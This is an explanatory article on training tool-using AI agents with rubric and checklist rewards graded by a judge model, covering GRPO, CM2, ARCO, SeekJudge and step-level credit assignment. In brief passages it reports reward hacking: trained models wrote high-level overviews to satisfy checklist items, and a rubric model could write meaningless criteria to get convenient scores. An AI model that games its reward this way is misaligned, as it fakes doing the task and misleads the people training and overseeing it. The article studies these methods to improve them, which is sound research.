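# Rubrics and checklists graded by a model as rewards for an agent's tool calls

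## What is a rubric reward, and where did it come from?

A rubric reward is a score, based on a written list of criteria, that is used to train a language model. A second language model, the judge, reads the first model's output and decides which criteria it meets, and a formula turns those decisions into a number. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers developed the method in 2025 for written answers, mostly to questions where no program can check whether an answer is good. They have since applied it to AI agents, which take actions as well as write text.

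The word "rubric" comes from education, where teachers grade essays against stated criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), defines a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing outputs. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric, or checklist, breaks quality down into items that the judge answers yes or no.

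### Agents, steps and trajectories

An agent is a language model that can call tools: programs that search, read files, query databases or send messages. A tool call consists of the tool's name and its arguments, the values that the agent fills in. Suppose a user asks an agent to email the team a summary of last month's customer feedback. One attempt might run like this:

| Step | Tool call | Tool response |
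|---|---|---|
| 1 | `query_database(table="feedback", period="last month")` | 212 comments, each with a customer number |
| 2 | `read_file(path="customers.csv")` | names, addresses and contract values |
| 3 | `write_file(path="summary.txt", text=...)` | file saved |
| 4 | `send_email(to="team", attachment="summary.txt")` | message sent |

The agent then tells the user that the email has been sent. Each row is a step, which consists of one action, usually a tool call, and the reasoning the agent writes before it. A turn runs from the user's request to the agent's closing reply, so a second turn begins if the user writes back to ask for a shorter version. The trajectory is the whole record of the attempt, including the reasoning, calls, tool responses and replies. *Self-Credit* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, treats the trajectory as a list with one triple per round, made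 up of the agent's thinking, its action and what the tool returned. The last entry is a pair, the agent's thinking and its final answer, because no tool responds to the answer.

Papers define "turn" differently. *Self-Credit* uses it for each round of thinking, acting and observing. *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses it for everything that follows one user message and calls the smaller units steps.

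### Reinforcement learning and GRPO

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a task. Some procedure assigns each attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make what it did in high-reward attempts more likely and what it did in low-reward attempts less likely. Nobody has to show the model a correct answer, but the model learns what the reward measures, which may differ from what its trainers intended.

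A raw reward means little without something to compare it with. A score of 0.55 may be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), handles this by training a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It drops the second network, samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same task and compares them with one another. If the attempts earn rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

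$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The advantage sets how strongly training reinforces an attempt, or suppresses it if the advantage is negative. In the basic version, every token (word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in the attempt gets the same advantage. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change the model.

Four attempts at the feedback task might earn rewards of 0.85, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.15. Their mean is 0.5, and the squared distances from it add up to 0.25. Dividing by four, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does in its formula, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.25. The advantages are therefore +1.4, +0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. Training pushes the model strongly towards the first attempt and away from the fourth, while the other two have little effect.

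Only differences within the group matter, and the division makes small differences count as much as large ones. Rewards of 0.514, 0.502, 0.498 and 0.486 produce the same four advantages. When attempts are nearly equal in quality, random variation in a judge's scores can thus affect training as much as a real difference would. If every attempt in the group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. *RePO* (2025) points out that this happens mostly on tasks that are too easy or too hard for the model. With a pass-or-fail reward, it happens whenever all four attempts fail, even if one went wrong only at the last step.

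### Where automatic checks run out

GRPO became known for its use in mathematics, where a program can compare the model's final answer with the known one. In coding, a program can run tests. Researchers call training with such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The score from each check is an outcome reward because it depends only on the end result.

Such checks work for parts of the feedback task. A program can confirm that an email went to the team, but it can't easily check whether the summary is faithful to the 212 comments or whether the agent had a good reason to open the customer file. One workaround is to compare the agent's calls with a reference list of correct calls, but then an agent that finds a different and equally good route fails the check. Zhang, Song and colleagues add that realistic requests often call for behaviour with no reference answer, such as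 asking a clarifying question or offering a suggestion.

The established alternative is to collect human preferences between pairs of outputs and train a reward model to predict them. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such models need many comparisons and tend to reward superficial features such as length and formatting. It is also hard to tell why a reward model gave a particular score.

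Agents' attempts are also long, so one reward covers many steps. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training assigns credit to parts of an attempt, puts typical agent attempts at 10 to more than 100 rounds of action. In one reported set-up for SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix real software faults, attempts averaged about 64 rounds and 131,000 tokens. Suppose a 40-step attempt fails because of a wrong call at step 3, and its advantage is −1.4. The algorithm then applies −1.4 to all 40 steps, including the ones the agent got right.

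This is inefficient but can still work. Sound steps also appear in successful attempts, where training reinforces them, so the wrong call should become distinguishable from them after enough attempts. But many attempts are needed, and each is long and expensive. Zhang warns against treating this as a general law, since the noise in training depends on more than the length of an attempt. The survey does cite one study of a system called RAGEN, in which agents given only end-of-task feedback drifted into repetitive, safe behaviour.

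A list of criteria can cover qualities that no program can test, and it gives credit for partial success. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues make partial credit their main argument for rubric rewards, because two attempts that both fall short can still earn different scores for GRPO to compare.

### Two methods from 2025

Written criteria were used in training before 2025. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) used a model to give feedback based on written principles, and OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024) scored safety behaviour against short true-or-false propositions. These criteria were general. Lists of criteria written for a single question were mostly used to test models, as in HealthBench, a medical benchmark with about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. In 2025, two papers used such question-specific lists for training.

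*Rubrics as Rewards*, from the data company Scale AI, has the simpler arithmetic. Each prompt $x$ comes with $k$ items. Item $j$ has a weight $w_j$, and the judge sets $c_j$ to 1 if the response $\hat y$ meets the item and to 0 if it does not. The reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

$$r(x,\hat y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,\hat y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Dividing by the total keeps rewards comparable between prompts with long and short lists. A verifiable reward is the special case where the list has only one item, "the answer matches the known one".

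The paper sorts items into four categories and gives each a fixed weight: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.8 for Pitfall, which covers common mistakes that a response should avoid. A rubric for the text of the feedback summary might contain one of each:

- names the most frequent complaint (Essential, 1.0)
- gives the number of comments behind it (Important, 0.7)
- suggests a next step (Optional, 0.3)
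- avoids naming individual customers (Pitfall, 0.8)

The weights add up to 2.8. A summary that meets every item except the optional one scores 2.5/2.8, or 0.89. A summary that names customers but meets every other item still scores 2.0/2.8, or 0.71.

Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation. They also tried an implicit version, in which the judge gets the whole list at once and returns a single rating from 1 to 10, which they rescale to between 0 and 1. The judge then weights the items itself, so nobody can tell from the rating how much each item affected it.

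OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o wrote the rubrics from each question and a reference answer. They had to produce 7 to 20 items per question, each specific enough for a non-expert to apply without looking anything up. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis, the rubric has seven items. The essential items require the correct dosing formula and a recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours. An important item requires an explanation of why the doctor should correct only part of the deficit at first. The datasets cover about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts, with an average of 7.5 items per prompt.

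The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model, using GRPO with groups of 16 responses and GPT-4o-mini as judge. For the baseline, the same judge rated responses from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In the first version of the paper, the baseline model scored 0.249 on a 1,000-prompt portion of HealthBench, and the best rubric-trained model scored 0.319, a relative gain of 28%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, accuracy rose from 34.1% to 38.6%, a relative gain of 13%. In an October 2025 revision, the best gains were 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond.

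The medical result is the larger of the two, but HealthBench also scores answers with a model and a list of criteria, so the test resembles the training. GPQA-Diamond has right answers, so it is the more independent test. The best model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond varied by about four percentage points between runs, nearly as much as the gap the test was meant to measure.

In another baseline, the judge had no rubric but could compare each response with the reference answer. The model trained this way scored 0.316 on HealthBench, almost as high as with the best rubric. The rubrics themselves drew on those reference answers. In a later experiment, training with rubrics that o3-mini wrote with a reference answer led to a score of 35.9%, compared with 32.4% when it wrote them without one. These results suggest that much of a rubric's benefit comes from giving the judge an expert's knowledge in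 a form that is easy to apply.

The implicit version also got the best scores on both HealthBench and GPQA-Diamond. The weighted sum reached at most 0.298 on HealthBench, and on GPQA-Diamond it did no better than the baseline without a rubric. The details of the weighting didn't matter much either, since removing the category labels raised the score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%. Rubrics did help when the judge was weak. With a seven-billion-parameter judge, using a rubric raised the trained model's score from 22.0% to 26.7%, but with a judge twice that size the gain was only 0.1 points.

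The other paper, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), took its criteria from the user's instruction and did not need a reference answer. Its method is called reinforcement learning from checklist feedback. The paper defines a checklist as a set of yes-or-no questions about a response, where the response is acceptable if and only if every answer is yes.

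A model can extract a checklist directly from an instruction, but the result may only restate the instruction in pieces. "Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models" favors a method that starts from failures. Four models of different sizes answer the instruction, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reads their answers and lists the ways a response could go wrong, giving each item an importance from 0 to 100. This method produced checklists for 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

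In early runs, models learned to cheat by writing a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself, which apparently satisfied many checklist items. Every checklist then received one universal item, at full weight, requiring the response to address the request directly, without off-topic material, and to suit the context.

Although the items are yes-or-no questions, the judge answers each with a number from 0 to 100. Viswanathan and colleagues average 25 samples of that number to reduce random variation. If a program can check an item exactly, such as whether a text contains a given word, they have a model write the program and average the program's result (0 or 100) with the judge's number. The response's score is the average over items, weighted by importance.

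Viswanathan and colleagues train the model with direct preference optimization (DPO) and leave algorithms of GRPO's general type to future work. For each instruction, the model writes two responses, and the researchers keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one checklist item. The higher-scoring response in each pair is labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". DPO then trains the model to favour the chosen response, and the exact scores play no further part.

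The experiments started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used five benchmarks. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench measure how well a model keeps to stated constraints. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a model's answers are preferred to another model's.

| Source of the training signal | IFEval (loose, per prompt) | InFoBench | FollowBench (all constraints met) | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
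| No further training | 75.0 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 73.0 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 75.8 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklists | 77.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The second row is the most informative because the judge and the number of samples were the same, yet the model got worse on all five tests without a checklist. One of the paper's examples shows how this can happen. The judge graded two Spanish translations of a greeting, one correct and the other a string of gibberish in several languages. It gave both 100 points without a checklist, but with one it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the gibberish 0.

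The paper's title overstates the results in its table. Skywork, a leading reward model at the time, scored slightly higher than checklists on Arena-Hard and much higher on AlpacaEval. The paper's main checklists never made the model worse, though their gain under IFEval's strict scoring was only a tenth of a point. Checklists extracted directly from the instruction did as well as the main ones on InFoBench but scored 2.5 points lower on FollowBench, and they left the model slightly worse on IFEval than before training.

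Checklist scores also did badly on safety, which matters for agents. On RewardBench, which tests whether a scoring method picks the better of two responses, they were right on 71.4% of the safety comparisons, against 93.0% for Skywork. The paper states that the method is no substitute for safety training. Grading also took a lot of computation, about four days on eight high-end graphics processors.

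### When the thing graded is an action

Both papers graded finished texts, and Gunjal and colleagues list tool use among the settings they had not tested. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses the same weighted sum with GRPO to train agents that search for sources and write research reports. There too, the judge applies the rubric to the report rather than to the tool calls, and a separate reward covers the use of search tools.

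An agent can choose the right tool and still give it a wrong argument. In the last step of the feedback task, `send_email` is the correct tool even if the agent sends the email to the company's whole customer list instead of the team. Rubrics for agents therefore tend to judge the choice of tool separately from its arguments. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026) has one category for whether the tool was appropriate and another for whether its arguments were correct, along with categories for completing the task and for staying true to what the tools returned. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), a report on a small model trained for agent work, scores the accuracy of tool calls and how much new information each round contributes to the task.

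Tool calls also have effects that may be irreversible. A poor answer produced in training can be discarded, but an email sent to the wrong people can't be unsent, and a deleted record may be lost permanently. Trainers therefore need a sandbox or a simulation. In *CM2*, which applies checklists to tool calls, a language model simulates the tools. Effects also complicate grading. According to Zhang's survey, the quality of a search query depends on what the search returns, which is unknown until the call has run. A judge therefore has to guess the query's value if it sees only the call, but if it also sees the response, it may mark down a sensible query that happened to find nothing.

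Whether a tool call is appropriate also depends on the user's request and what the agent has already done. Reading `customers.csv` makes sense if the user wants to know which large accounts complained, but if the user wants only the common themes, the same call exposes personal data unnecessarily. To tell these cases apart, the judge needs the request, the earlier calls and their responses. Even with the full trajectory, the judge sees only query results, as the agent did, and not the whole database. Zhang separates three reasons why a step may look bad afterwards: the agent had the information and chose poorly, the agent lacked information that no available action could have supplied, or the agent was right to look for information but found nothing. Only the first is a mistake, and according to the survey, most current methods for assigning credit do not explicitly distinguish it from the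 other two.

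## How does a judge grade a single tool call?

To grade a tool call, a judge needs criteria and some part of the trajectory to read. Published methods differ in both. Some show the judge only the call and what came before it, while others also include the tool's response or wait until the whole attempt is over. The verdict can be a set of yes-or-no answers, a number, or a label such as "wrong action".

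### A checklist written in advance

In the CM2 method, Zhang and colleagues prepare one checklist for each turn before training starts. GPT-5 reads a recorded conversation in which an assistant used tools to handle a user's requests, infers what each user message required, and writes a short list of yes-or-no items for it. This costs about $0.10 per conversation, or roughly $800 for the 8,000 conversations in the training set.

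Each item has eight fields. The paper's example comes from a conversation about paying for a van, with a target payment of $500. The actual payment is higher, so the assistant should suggest cheaper options instead of writing a caption.

| Field | What it holds | In the van example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The passage in the recording that the item comes from | The assistant's remark that the van exceeds the target |
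| Focus | Where to look: reasoning, tool call, tool response or final reply | Final reply |
| Question | A yes-or-no question | Does the assistant propose cheaper options instead of a caption? |
| Pass condition | What must be true for a "yes" | The reply offers at least one way to lower the cost and has no caption |
| Failure examples | Typical ways to fail | Writes the caption anyway; offers no alternative |
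| Strictness | Whether a failure stops the conversation | Yes |
| Dependency | Items that the agent must meet first | One earlier item |
| Weight | Share of the turn's score | 0.2 |

CM2 has to be strict because the user's messages come from the recording and can't change. If the agent skips a step that the next message depends on, the rest of the conversation makes no sense, so CM2 ends the attempt. Dependencies prevent an agent from earning credit for analysing search results it never retrieved. The weights in each turn add up to 1.

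GPT-5 must also limit each item to one condition that the judge can observe in the trajectory, and leave out purely stylistic points. It must decide whether an argument has to match exactly or a near match will do. Items can't refer to step numbers, and they must allow a different procedure if it leads to the same verifiable result. An agent can therefore meet an item at any step in the turn, even if the recorded assistant took a different route.

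During training, a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time, acts as judge after every step. For each item, it reads the conversation so far, the item and the matching passage from the recording. It restates the question, then checks that the part named under "focus" is present, that the pass condition holds in full and, going through the failure examples one by one, that none applies. The item passes only if all three checks succeed. Zhang and colleagues argue that a judge answers such narrow questions more consistently than it gives open-ended ratings.

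CM2 credits a step when an item changes from unmet to met. The judge therefore assesses the state of the turn after the call, and a call that achieves nothing neither earns nor loses credit. Under the rules, GPT-5 must not limit the number of tool calls. In the feedback task, an agent that opened `customers.csv` without needing it would keep its full score unless an item specifically covered that file.

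### Grading two versions of an email

The following checklist for the `send_email` call is an invented example in the style of CM2, with some fields left out. It compares two versions of the call:

- Version A: `send_email(to="team", attachment="summary.txt")`
- Version B: `send_email(to="all-customers", attachment="summary.txt")`

In both cases, the summary is accurate and contains no personal data.

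| Item | Pass condition | Strict | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timing | The agent saved the summary before this call | No | 0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Recipient | `to` names the team and nobody else | Yes | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| 3. Attachment | The attached file is the summary from step 3 | No | 0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Privacy | The file has no customer names, addresses or contract values | Yes | 0.2 | Yes | Yes |
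| 5. Confirmation | The tool's response confirms that the message went out | No | 0.1 | Yes | Yes |

Version A scores 1.0. Version B fails one item and gets a weighted sum of 0.7, a fairly good score for a call that sent an internal document to every customer. If that item is strict, meaning that failing it sets the whole score to zero, version B gets 0. The choice of which items are strict matters more here than the exact weights.

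To grade this checklist, the judge also has to read more than the call itself. Item 3 depends on an earlier call, item 4 on the text that the agent wrote in step 3, and item 5 on the tool's response. For item 2, the judge has to know who is on each mailing list. The name `all-customers` makes this clear, but if the argument were `list-07`, the judge would need a description of the list or would have to guess.

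### One list for every call

Writing a checklist for each task takes a strong model and a recording of someone doing the task well. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Tool Use in Agents via Experience-Driven Adaptive Guidance*, avoid this by using the same ten yes-or-no items for every call to every tool. Their judge reads the context, the tool's description, the arguments and the response. Two items cover the decision to act:

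- whether the agent should call a tool now
- whether it chose an appropriate one

Four cover the arguments:

- whether all the required ones are there
- whether the tool supports them
- whether they have the right format
- whether their values fit the context

The last four cover the response:

- whether it is informative
- whether it fits the tool's purpose
- whether it is correct for the given arguments
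- whether it helps with the task

The judge returns ten answers, each a one or a zero, with a short explanation. Keeping the answers separate helps distinguish the agent's mistakes from tool failures. For example, six ones followed by four zeros mean that the agent made a sensible call but the tool failed. If a trainer added up the answers, the agent would lose four points for the tool's failure.

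Wang and colleagues have a model turn the answers into written advice about each tool, rather than into a reward. Agents read this advice in later tasks. With it, the average success rate of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rose from 74.4% to 81.8% across three benchmarks. The advice helped more when the judge was more capable. On BFCL-V3, a function-calling benchmark, the agent scored 58.3% without advice, 62.2% with Qwen3-8B as the judge, and 67.0% with a large model as the judge.

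Version B of the email would probably score eight out of ten on this list. It uses the right tool with well-formed arguments, and loses points only because the values don't fit the context and the response doesn't help with the task. None of the ten items covers permission or harm. If a tool changes its environment and returns nothing, like the command that creates a folder, the judge gives the call full marks on all four response items so that the empty response doesn't count against it. If `send_email` returned nothing, version B would score nine out of ten. This rule is reasonable for creating folders, but deleting a record could earn the same four points without any check on what the agent deleted.

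*TRCA* (2026) also uses items written before training, with one shared library for each type of task. The items describe what changes between the states before and after an action. Evidence items give credit when an action uncovers facts relevant to the task, invalidity items subtract credit for actions that the environment can't carry out, and a third group covers execution. A language model writes the items, but no judge model runs during training. Grading therefore takes little compute, but this presumably restricts the items to things that a program can recognise.

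### Criteria written for each action

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARCO*, go to the opposite extreme and generate new criteria for every action. They train a separate rubric model for this. It reads the question, the trajectory so far and the agent's next action, but not the tool's response to that action. It then writes $K = 3$ criteria and gives the action a score $d_{t,j}$ between −1 and 1 on each. The score for step $t$ is the mean:

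$$s_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} d_{t,j}$$

One example is the question "When was the university where Sergei Tokarev was a professor founded?" The agent has to find the university first and then its founding year. It makes sense to grade the first search on whether the query targets the right person, and the final answer on whether the evidence supports it. An agent that correctly guesses "1755" would get full marks if only the answer were checked.

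Nobody labels the individual steps during reinforcement learning. Instead, the rubric model learns to make the step scores in an attempt $\tau$ add up to the outcome $R(\tau)$, which is 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. Training minimises the average of

$$\Big(\sum_t s_t - R(\tau)\Big)^2$$

plus a penalty for drifting away from the model's initial way of writing criteria. It learned that style from examples by GPT-5.4. According to Tian and colleagues, without the penalty the model could fill its rubrics with meaningless text that happens to produce convenient scores.

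Many different sets of step scores can satisfy the sum. In a correct attempt with two searches and an answer, scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 satisfy it, but so do 0, 0 and 1. The mean over criteria also has no equivalent of a strict item. If version B of the email scored +0.8 for timing, +0.6 for the attachment and −1 for the recipient, its step score would still be slightly positive.

Tian and colleagues tested ARCO on three sets of questions that require combining several facts. The agent could only search or give a final answer. They trained two small open models and compared seven training signals. Two earlier methods, Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, reward only a matching final answer. Three others apply a rubric to the whole attempt. *Rubrics as Rewards* uses a fixed rubric for each question, CARMO writes its rubric at scoring time, and RLER updates its rubrics during training. AgentPRM scores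 each step without written criteria. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched exactly for Qwen3-4B, one of the two models.

| Training signal | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matching (Search-R1) | 39.4 | 63.4 | 24.8 |
| Answer matching (R1-Searcher) | 41.0 | 62.0 | 26.0 |
| Whole-attempt rubric, fixed | 38.0 | 61.4 | 26.6 |
| Whole-attempt rubric (CARMO) | 34.8 | 59.4 | 22.2 |
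| Whole-attempt rubric (RLER) | 32.2 | 61.0 | 24.4 |
| Step scores, no rubric (AgentPRM) | 38.6 | 62.0 | 25.8 |
| Step rubrics (ARCO) | 42.8 | 65.2 | 27.4 |

ARCO beat the best alternative by 0.8 to 2.8 points with both models on all three sets. Each score is based on 500 questions, so chance alone could explain a gap of that size in any one comparison. Each score also comes from the version of the model that did best on those same questions. Even so, chance probably doesn't explain all six wins.

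The rubrics for whole attempts did surprisingly badly, scoring below both answer-matching methods in 17 of 18 comparisons across both models. These questions have short, known answers, so a program can already check the result almost perfectly, and a judge adds little except noise. The result suggests that adding a rubric to a reliable check can make training worse, but it isn't evidence about tasks without a known answer, which rubrics were developed for.

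A further analysis tested whether ARCO's step scores distinguish successful attempts from failed ones. It used AUROC, the probability that an action from a successful attempt scores higher than one from a failed attempt, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC was 0.82 to 0.87 for final answers but only 0.58 to 0.65 for searches. The searches are the tool calls, so ARCO's scores are weakest on the steps where an outcome reward gives the least guidance. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the sum constraint, which ties the last step to the outcome more directly than earlier steps. AUROC slightly understates the quality of the search scores, since a good search can be part of an attempt that fails later.

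The criteria were only moderately specific. In one test, GPT-4o-mini was given a rubric and four actions from the same attempt and had to pick the action the rubric was written for. It was right 42% to 55% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. One rubric mentioned a search for "the missing person's birth date" without naming the person, and the judge picked a search for a different astronaut.

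### Judging with hindsight

A judge that has seen the rest of the attempt can tell whether a call turned out to be useful. *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this hindsight to produce training data for a judge that takes less compute to run. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, reads complete attempts and marks each call 0 or 1 for necessity and for quality. Necessity is 1 if the call made real progress towards the answer, and quality is 1 if its arguments were right. The label is the product of the two marks, so it is 1 only when both are 1.

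A three-billion-parameter model then learns to predict these labels from 10,000 attempts. To grade a call, it reads the trajectory only up to the tool's response and returns a probability. Like older reward models, it doesn't write criteria or reasons, but its training labels came from a two-item rubric.

Because the two marks are multiplied, both work like strict items. Version B of the email would get 0 for quality and therefore 0 overall. A needless look at `customers.csv` would get 0 for necessity, so this is the first method here that penalises it without an item written for that file.

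Ma and colleagues combined the call scores with a reward for the final answer and trained agents to answer questions by searching and to solve mathematics problems with Python code. Average accuracy was 1.2 to 2.2 points higher than with the answer reward alone in all eight combinations of task, model size and algorithm. Scoring only the quality of calls gave the lowest accuracy, apparently because the agents made too many calls. Scoring only their necessity reduced the number of calls, but Ma and colleagues suggest that it may have made the calls worse. They also trained a model on the same data to score entire attempts, and rewarding agents with its scores worked less well than the answer reward alone, which fits the pattern in ARCO. All of these tasks had checkable answers.

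*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that grades every step after the attempt is over. It is for agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing, so the steps are mostly clicks rather than calls with named arguments. Long attempts produce many screenshots, and the judge is less accurate when it reads them all together. Wan and colleagues took cases in which one screenshot settled whether the agent had succeeded, and always showed the judge that screenshot. As they added others from the same attempt, the judge's F1 score fell from 68 to 61. (F1 combines precision, the share of positive verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of actual positives that the judge finds.) Adding meaningless images of the same size did not cause a similar drop, so the cause seems to be competing content rather than length.

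SeekJudge therefore splits the work into four roles, all played by one nine-billion-parameter model:

1. The first role compares the screenshots before and after each step and writes down what changed.
2. The second works out which button or field each click hit. Together, these notes form a timeline in text.
3. The third reads the timeline and, if something is unclear, picks a screenshot and asks a question about it.
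4. The fourth answers the question from that screenshot alone.

After at most eight rounds of questions, the third role gives the whole attempt seven scores, including one for progress and one for how reliable the evidence of success is. It also sorts every step into one of nine classes, each with a fixed score.

| Class | Meaning | Score | Counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Completes part of the task | +0.15 | No |
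| Correct decision | Picks the right option when the choice takes more than matching text | +0.10 | No |
| Error correction | Reverses an earlier mistake | +0.05 | No |
| Neutral | On the right path, nothing special | 0 | No |
| Off path | A detour or part of a wrong strategy | −0.05 | No |
| Missed correction | Carries on despite a visible warning | −0.05 | No |
| Wrong action | A mistake that a later step uses or that spoils the result | −0.15 | Yes |
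| Meaningless | Repeats an action with a known result for no reason | −0.05 | Yes |
| False claim | Reports an unfinished task as done | −0.15 | Yes |

The judge can't assign several of these classes when the step happens. Whether a mistake is a "wrong action" depends on what the agent does with it later. Version B of the email would be a wrong action because it spoils the result. The needless look at `customers.csv` would be off path, which carries a third of the penalty and doesn't count as an error in tests of the judge.

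### How well judges find bad steps

Tests of judges define a bad step differently. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) has 987 cases that pair a wrong action with a corrected one. For one of its four sources, the errors include choosing the wrong tool, passing wrong arguments and doing part of the task before an earlier part it depends on. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also counts every later step that depends on a mistake as wrong until the agent corrects the mistake. In CUAStepBench, the test that accompanies SeekJudge, a step is wrong only if it harms the final result or a later step uses its faulty output. A judge that matched those labels perfectly would still approve a step that read private data unnecessarily, if it had neither effect.

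AgentProcessBench, the benchmark closest to the tool calls discussed here, has 1,000 attempts at tasks using search engines, command lines and customer-service tools. People labelled 8,509 steps as helpful (+1), neutral (0) or wrong (−1), and two annotators working independently agreed on 89.1% of them. Three leading models (DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) agreed with the final labels on only 67% to 72%. The annotators could consult the models' labels as they worked, which if anything should have raised that agreement. Fan and colleagues tested 20 models as judges and found that they lean towards positive labels and have trouble telling a harmless exploratory step from a mistake.

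Grading steps is worth attempting because an outcome reward would punish the correct steps in failed attempts and reinforce the wrong steps in successful ones. By the same labels, in the function-calling part of the test, 64% of the steps in failed attempts were correct. In another part, with harder research questions, 12% of the steps in successful attempts were wrong.

CUAStepBench is a harder test. It contains 278 attempts with 5,634 labelled steps, of which only about 500 are errors. The best result in its table is an F1 of 45.7 on those errors (48.7% precision, 43.0% recall), from the SeekJudge method with two large models in place of its own small one. With the small model, SeekJudge reached an F1 of 38.0, about the same as an earlier method using GPT-5-mini.

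These percentages mean that the best judge finds about 215 of the 500 errors, misses 285, and wrongly flags about 225 correct steps. It is right on about 91% of steps, as is a judge that calls every step correct. In an average attempt, which has 20 steps and just under two errors, the best judge catches just under one error, misses about one, and wrongly flags about one correct step.

Several facts suggest that results would be better elsewhere. Wan and colleagues chose to keep cases where their own system was unsure of the outcome. An independent expert who judged the same attempts reached an F1 of only 82.2 on the simpler question of whether each one succeeded. The steps are also clicks on a screen, which are harder to interpret than a call with named arguments. The strongest automatic judge of whole attempts in the comparison, based on GPT-5.5, has no result for single steps.

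A reward can work even with a judge this unreliable, as long as its mistakes are random. The judge flags 43% of the bad steps and about 4% of the good ones, so a bad step is roughly ten times as likely to lose points. Over thousands of attempts, the agent would learn from that difference to avoid the errors. But about half of the flagged steps are good, so the reward for one attempt is weak evidence of which steps were at fault.

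A judge's mistakes don't average out over many attempts if they follow a pattern. If the judge regularly flags a cautious extra check as a detour, training will suppress such checks. If it never flags opening the customer file, the agent gets no signal to stop doing so.

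## How do verdicts on items become a training signal for each step?

A judge can decide which items an agent met, but the trainer still has to decide which of the agent's steps to reinforce. This involves two independent choices. One is how finely to judge the behaviour, from a single overall verdict to dozens of small items. The other is how finely to assign the reward, which can go to the whole attempt, to each turn or to each step. Zhang and colleagues call these criteria granularity and assignment granularity.

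*Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO* (Dumitru, Rane and colleagues, 2026) combines very fine criteria with a single reward per attempt. One task, with a 47-item rubric, asks an agent to count billing tickets in a support system, trace the author of a comment and work out an average feedback rate. In a sample attempt of 14 calls, the agent correctly looked up the "billing" tag, but when it needed the feedback data, it made five calls to a tool for stock-market prices. The reward is the share of essential items the agent meets, so in training the useful lookup and the five stock-market calls would get the same advantage.

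This still works to a degree. Dumitru and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, on 3,000 such tasks and tested it on MCP Atlas, a tool-use benchmark that also scores agents with rubrics. The pass rate rose from 15.8% to 31.9% at the lower of two thresholds and from 7.7% to 17.3% at the higher one. The trained agent repeated fewer calls and more often ended the task on its own instead of reaching the step limit. Assigning reward to individual steps should help an agent learn faster which calls were useful.

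### Credit for the step that meets an item

In CM2, a step $s$ earns a reward of 1 for item $c$ if the item changes from unmet to met at that step and the agent had already met all of the item's prerequisites. Otherwise the reward is 0. Suppose the checklist for the feedback task has these three items:

| Item | Prerequisite | Weight | Step that meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The query returned last month's comments | None | 0.3 | 1 (query) |
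| 2. The saved summary matches the comments | Item 1 | 0.4 | 3 (write file) |
| 3. The summary went to the team and nobody else | Item 2 | 0.3 | 4 (send email) |

The order in which the agent meets the items affects its reward. If the agent made up a summary before querying the database, and the summary happened to match the comments, item 2 would switch to "met" while item 1 was still unmet. The agent would earn nothing for item 2, either then or later, because the item could no longer switch.

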